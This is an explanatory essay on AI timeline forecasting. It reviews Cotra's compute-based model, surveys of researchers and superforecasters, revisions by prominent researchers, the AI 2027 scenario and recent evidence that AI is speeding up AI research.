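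Yudkowsky thought this uncertainty was a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. If deep learning would not produce it until the 2050s, he thought researchers would probably find a better method first. According to *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the debate, he expected new methods to make training less like evolution's blind search and more like a child's efficient learning.

Karnofsky had already argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that the model could at least set rough bounds. During this century, he wrote, developers would go from having too little compute to run a brain-sized model to having enough to satisfy even cautious estimates. If something else then held AI back, people would have decades and strong incentives to fix it. This is a good argument against confidently ruling out advanced AI this century, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to expect it in 2035 or 2065. Even the upper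 bound is uncertain. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that repeating evolution would also mean simulating the environment in which animals evolved, which could take far more compute than simulating their brains.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. He also noticed that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested largely on a single study of image recognition.

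Yudkowsky was right that a date can't be predicted from comparisons with the brain alone, since most of the timing information in Cotra's model comes from its growth rates. But so far AI has advanced mainly by scaling up deep learning, as she assumed, rather than through the kind of new method he had in mind.

### What superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. About 30 of them answered questions that correspond roughly to Cotra's inputs. Some argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting budgets.

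| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $50 million for GPT-4 in 2022 |
| Time for spending to double | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 to 2 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8 months for language models |

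The superforecasters' figure for the largest run was probably too low when they made it. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, notes that OpenAI seems to have finished training GPT-4 two months before the tournament ended, though it had not yet announced the model. Their forecast of later growth was a bigger mistake, since it implies that the largest run would cost about $300 million in 2050. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues found, a cost of $50 million in 2022 would reach $300 million in about two years.

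Both price forecasts were wrong by 2023, but Cotra's was closer. The superforecasters did better on algorithms, although their question was only about image recognition. The later estimates cover only a few years, while most of the forecasts run to 2050 or 2100, so growth could still slow toward the forecast rates.

Putting the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. With those inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters' own median answer was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. They also gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, even though the chance by 2100 cannot be lower than the chance by 2070, so few of them can have thought hard about how the questions fit together.

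### The model from late 2026

Cotra's model extended Moravec's method, which had estimated only the speed needed to run a brain-like program, by estimating the computation needed for training. A computer with the speed Moravec gave the brain would need about ten trillion years to train the medium-horizon network. Cotra also treated spending and algorithms as separate trends and gave a probability for each year.

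Her 2050 median now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten puts the error at about 20 years, but this is measured against newer forecasts, since transformative AI by her definition has not arrived. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. She was fairly close on prices and spending. Her largest error was on algorithms. She expected their efficiency to rise about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year.

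Cotra had said she spent the least time on this input. She started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate for matching AlexNet, an easy target by 2019, then assumed even slower progress for transformative AI. The threefold figure is itself disputed, since Gundlach and colleagues found about 2.1-fold a year.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research. Its median was 2043, but with the observed growth rates it gives 2030. One poorly researched input can therefore account for much of the difference between Cotra's forecast and recent ones.

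The anchors remain untested. Grok 4's training run in 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, that would equal about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is ten times the lifetime anchor but a thousandth of the short-horizon one. If this adjusted figure grew 10.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030, but compute would have to keep growing at its recent pace despite limits on power, chips and money.

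Later models, like Cotra's, separate the compute that AI needs from the compute that developers can afford, but they no longer use the brain to estimate how much AI needs. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 estimates this from scaling laws, and its default settings gave a median forecast of 2036. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead bases its forecasts on the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which researchers can measure again with each new model.

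## 2022 to 2026: expectations move sharply

In the summer of 2022, AI researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, only a year earlier than in 2016. Fourteen months later, the 50% date was 2047. Between the two forecasts, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the stronger model GPT-4, and two of the field's best-known researchers publicly moved their own dates earlier. The growth of training compute was already known, since OpenAI had published its chart of that growth in 2018.

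### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| When researchers answered | Summer 2022 | Fall 2023 | December 2024 |
| Where they had published | Two conferences | Six venues | The same six venues |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

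The 2024 results appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last column come from Portfolio, which also describes the sample. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people and got 2,052 responses, then removed the responses of people it had invited by mistake.

The 2023 survey covered four more venues than the 2022 one, so a change in who answered could have produced the earlier date. Grace and colleagues checked and found that the extra venues made no notable difference. The shift also appears in the form of the question that drew more cautious answers. In 2023, people who filled in probabilities put even odds 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years that the 2022 survey gave for both forms combined.

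Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey may have leaned toward an alarmist view. Such a bias could explain a change between survey rounds only if the bias itself changed, and worried researchers may have become more willing to answer after a year of public warnings about AI. In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This is some evidence against such a bias, but the researchers who answered may still have held different opinions from those who didn't.

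Forecasts for specific tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. This is partly because most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. It helps to compare waiting times instead of dates.

| Forecast | Wait in 2022 | Wait in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
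| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 years | 4 years | −43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 years | 24 years | −37% |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 142 years | 93 years | −35% |
| A task ten years away in 2022, with the average change | 10 years | 8 years | −20% |

Even in proportional terms, researchers revised their general forecasts by nearly twice as much as their forecasts for single tasks. Perhaps they had learned more about how many different tasks one system could do than about how soon AI would write a hit song or fold laundry. This is a guess, because Grace and colleagues did not ask respondents why their views had changed.

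Researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but they did not become more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion after it. Respondents to the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys rated an argument that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Each time, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

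### Hinton, Bengio and Metaculus

Geoffrey Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. In May, after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He told the *New York Times* that his earlier estimate had been 30 to 50 years or even longer. His two accounts of that earlier estimate differ slightly, and both are recollections rather than quotations from a published forecast.

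Hinton's reasons had more to do with how digital networks learn than with the growth of compute. Thousands of copies of one network can each train on different data and then pool the changes to their weights, whereas people can share knowledge only slowly, through language. He also noted that the largest language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as the brain but stored far more facts than any person knows. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning method than the brain's. If he is right, forecasts that start from a brain-sized network, as Cotra's did, could overestimate the compute needed.

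Yoshua Bengio had thought human-level AI was a few decades to a century away. In 2023 he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with at least 90% confidence. Systems like ChatGPT had mastered language sooner than he expected, and he thought the main thing still missing, deliberate reasoning, might take only years to add. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not join them in expecting human-level AI sooner, and continued to argue that language models lacked an understanding of the physical world.

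Forecasters on the website Metaculus changed their estimates even more, and some did so earlier. One long-running question is when a single AI system will pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on a broad exam and on programming problems. The typical forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to less than ten by early 2025. On a companion question with an easier definition, the forecast date moved about a decade closer in the spring of 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, when Google and DeepMind announced several strong models within weeks of each other.

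Metaculus forecasters are self-selected and many follow AI closely, so they do not represent researchers or the public. The timing of their revisions is still useful evidence, because a group that read research announcements as they came out had begun to revise its forecasts before there was a popular product to react to.

### Products or compute?

OpenAI's compute chart, Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws and GPT-3 were all public by mid-2020. Yet the forecast date in the 2022 survey had barely moved, which suggests that they had not been enough to persuade most researchers.

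People who already thought about AI in terms of compute revised their timelines first. Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Most researchers seem to have revised theirs later, between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023. The timing suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 contributed, but during the same months Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings, thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers could have changed their minds after using GPT-4 or after hearing that Hinton had changed his.

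The two explanations also overlap. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so researchers who were impressed by it were partly responding to scale, even if they didn't think of it that way. But they could not have predicted from a scaling law that the model would pass a bar exam or write working programs from a description. Most people needed to see these abilities before the trend in compute meant much to them.

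On this reading, compute growth did much to produce the systems that then changed people's expectations. Training compute grew about fourfold a year for more than a decade before the average researcher's forecast moved by more than a year or two.

### Was scaling running out?

Soon after researchers had shortened their timelines, many people in the industry began to doubt that scaling up pretraining would keep working. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. In November 2024 *The Information* reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other outlets reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic.

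Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had leveled off. In December he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because chips keep improving but there is only one internet to train on. People took his view seriously because he had been an early believer in scale. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users found it only modestly better than its predecessors.

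A month later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the best evidence that much of the field did not think scaling would be enough.

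The survey question did not cover timing, however, and someone can believe that AGI needs a new idea and still expect that idea soon. An October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, suggests that many hold both views.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | It already exists | 22.3% |
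| | Within two years | 24.3% |
| | In three to five years | 19.4% |
| | Never | 3.9% |
| Are current methods enough? | No, AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| | Perhaps | 26.2% |
| | Yes | 19.4% |

Two-thirds of the 103 respondents thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and just over half thought it needed a breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 people held both views. The poll is small, and it defines AGI as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. That standard is much easier to meet than HLMI, so the poll's dates can't be compared with those from AI Impacts.

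By the time of the AAAI report, developers had found another way to use compute. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers train it on many problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. Its answers also improve when it has longer to think, so extra compute helps after training as well as during it.

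Epoch AI tracks progress with an index that combines scores from many tests. On this index, reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since they first arrived, while other models have still improved by 6 points a year. The doubters were right that gains from pretraining had become smaller and more expensive, but wrong if they expected AI as a whole to slow down.

Whether reasoning models count as a success for scaling depends on how scaling is defined. They needed a new training method, as the AAAI's respondents might point out, but the method works by using more compute in training and for each answer. The AI100 study, which a committee of experts publishes every five years, gives a similar account. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition attributes the main advances of the past five years to scaling, but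 finds that limits on data and compute are pushing developers toward reasoning and toward using more compute per answer.

Something similar had happened after AlexNet, when better network designs made good use of extra compute. A forecaster who looked at only one method could correctly predict its plateau each time and still underestimate overall progress.

### How recent forecasts scored

The speed-up surprised most forecasters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own and several groups' predictions with what had happened by October 2026.

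| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 4% of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
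| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | An AI solution to a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by about 2054 | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave even odds that AI would solve a problem of this kind by 2050. In 2024 their estimate was about four years later, although they had moved their forecast for HLMI five years earlier. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, came less than two years after the 2024 survey.

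Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He attributes his errors partly to not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He therefore often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the old one. In his judgment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

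These misses are not independent, because a single acceleration in systems that solve well-defined problems would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low. Todd also chose which predictions to score, though he included several that make him look bad. But most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he finds none so far.

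That last result matters for timelines because many disagreements about AGI are about what better test scores will lead to. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey that asked people to forecast the year's results and say when they expected HLMI. Those who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not statistically significant.

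Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Lifland, who coauthored the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median forecast for AGI of around 2031 at the time, while Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that it is several decades away. They differ over whether high scores soon lead to AI that can do research and transform the economy, so the accuracy of their one-year forecasts is weak evidence of whose timeline is right.

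### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament of superforecasters, now questions a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results, in which most forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI laboratory heads. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of a solution at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

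The panel's June 2026 update used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives people and AI the same software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expected this horizon to reach eight hours, about a day's work.

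| Group | Horizon expected at the end of 2026 | Even odds of reaching eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or they did not check their two answers against each other. The superforecasters' two answers were more consistent. Their date was earlier than the experts', a reversal from 2022, when superforecasters had been very skeptical about the growth of AI.

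AI progressed faster than any of the three groups expected. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Todd notes that AI had reached three hours in April, so the public's forecast for December came true at about the time people made it.

### The AI Futures Project lengthens, then shortens

Few forecasters have revised their timelines as often or as openly as the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. The group considered this the single most likely course of events, but its members' median dates were later. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2028 for AGI when the scenario came out and had moved it to around 2030 by November 2025.

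In December 2025 the group published a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than its April model had. The date moved back mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before that point.

The group also checked the scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that by early 2026 measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at that pace, the period of very rapid progress that *AI 2027* places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Counting from April 2025, that would move the period to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%, and notes that the scenario was too cautious about revenue. It gave the largest AI company yearly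 revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The overall figure for the pace of progress depends on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo counted each prediction separately instead of grouping similar ones, the average in their February analysis rose from about 65% to 75%, and the median was 84%. They preferred the lower average. They also expected progress to slow as training compute and the number of researchers grew more slowly, unless AI itself compensated.

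In November 2026, the group announced that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Before this update, even the member with the shortest timeline had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all," Kokotajlo wrote, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

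The forecast date moved later when the group lowered its estimate of how much AI helps AI research, and earlier when the group raised it again. A modest error in this estimate can shift the date by years because the effect compounds. If AI speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research further.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most influential evidence on that input came from METR on November 5, 2026. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from AI's help with research.

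Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Mother Jones quotes one skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Others question how independent METR can be when it needs the company's cooperation to see anything.

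Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The AI Futures Project's main reason for its November update was also an estimate that AI was speeding up research at one company, so its forecast and METR's report should probably not count as independent warnings.

If METR is right, growth in compute doesn't explain the acceleration well. Steady growth of about fivefold a year could explain steady progress, but not a doubling of the pace. An obvious candidate is AI systems that can write and run experiments, which developers barely had in early 2024.

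A simplified calculation illustrates the size of the effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of progress, doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 225-fold a year (15 × 15). If training compute still grows only fivefold, algorithms have to become 45 times as efficient each year, and compute's share of the progress falls from about 60% to about 30%.

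A rise from threefold to 45-fold is large enough to cast some doubt on the assumptions. Developers can most easily train models on well-specified tasks, so scores on them may have risen faster than general ability. Anthropic's compute may also have grown faster than the industry trend, which would have given its researchers more for both experiments and training.

If AI's help accounts for more than half of the extra speed, as METR thinks, it accounts for only a quarter to a half of all current progress at Anthropic. Compute growth could easily contribute as much. AI's help also depends on compute, because AI assistants and the experiments they propose both run on chips.

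Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected the automation of AI research to begin with coding. They described a first stage in which AI tools make people faster but still have to wait for human oversight. In a second stage, AI handles parts of a project alone, and in a third it runs whole cycles of research. One participant expected future tools to make coding five times as fast. Most were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating research, but they disagreed greatly about when it would come and how fast it would be.

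The size of the first-stage gain depends on what limits research. If AI makes coding five times as fast and coding takes half of a researcher's time, the whole project takes 60% as long, so research goes about 1.7 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. For a much larger speedup, AI would also have to choose better experiments or get more from each one, because the number of experiments a company can run still depends on its supply of chips.
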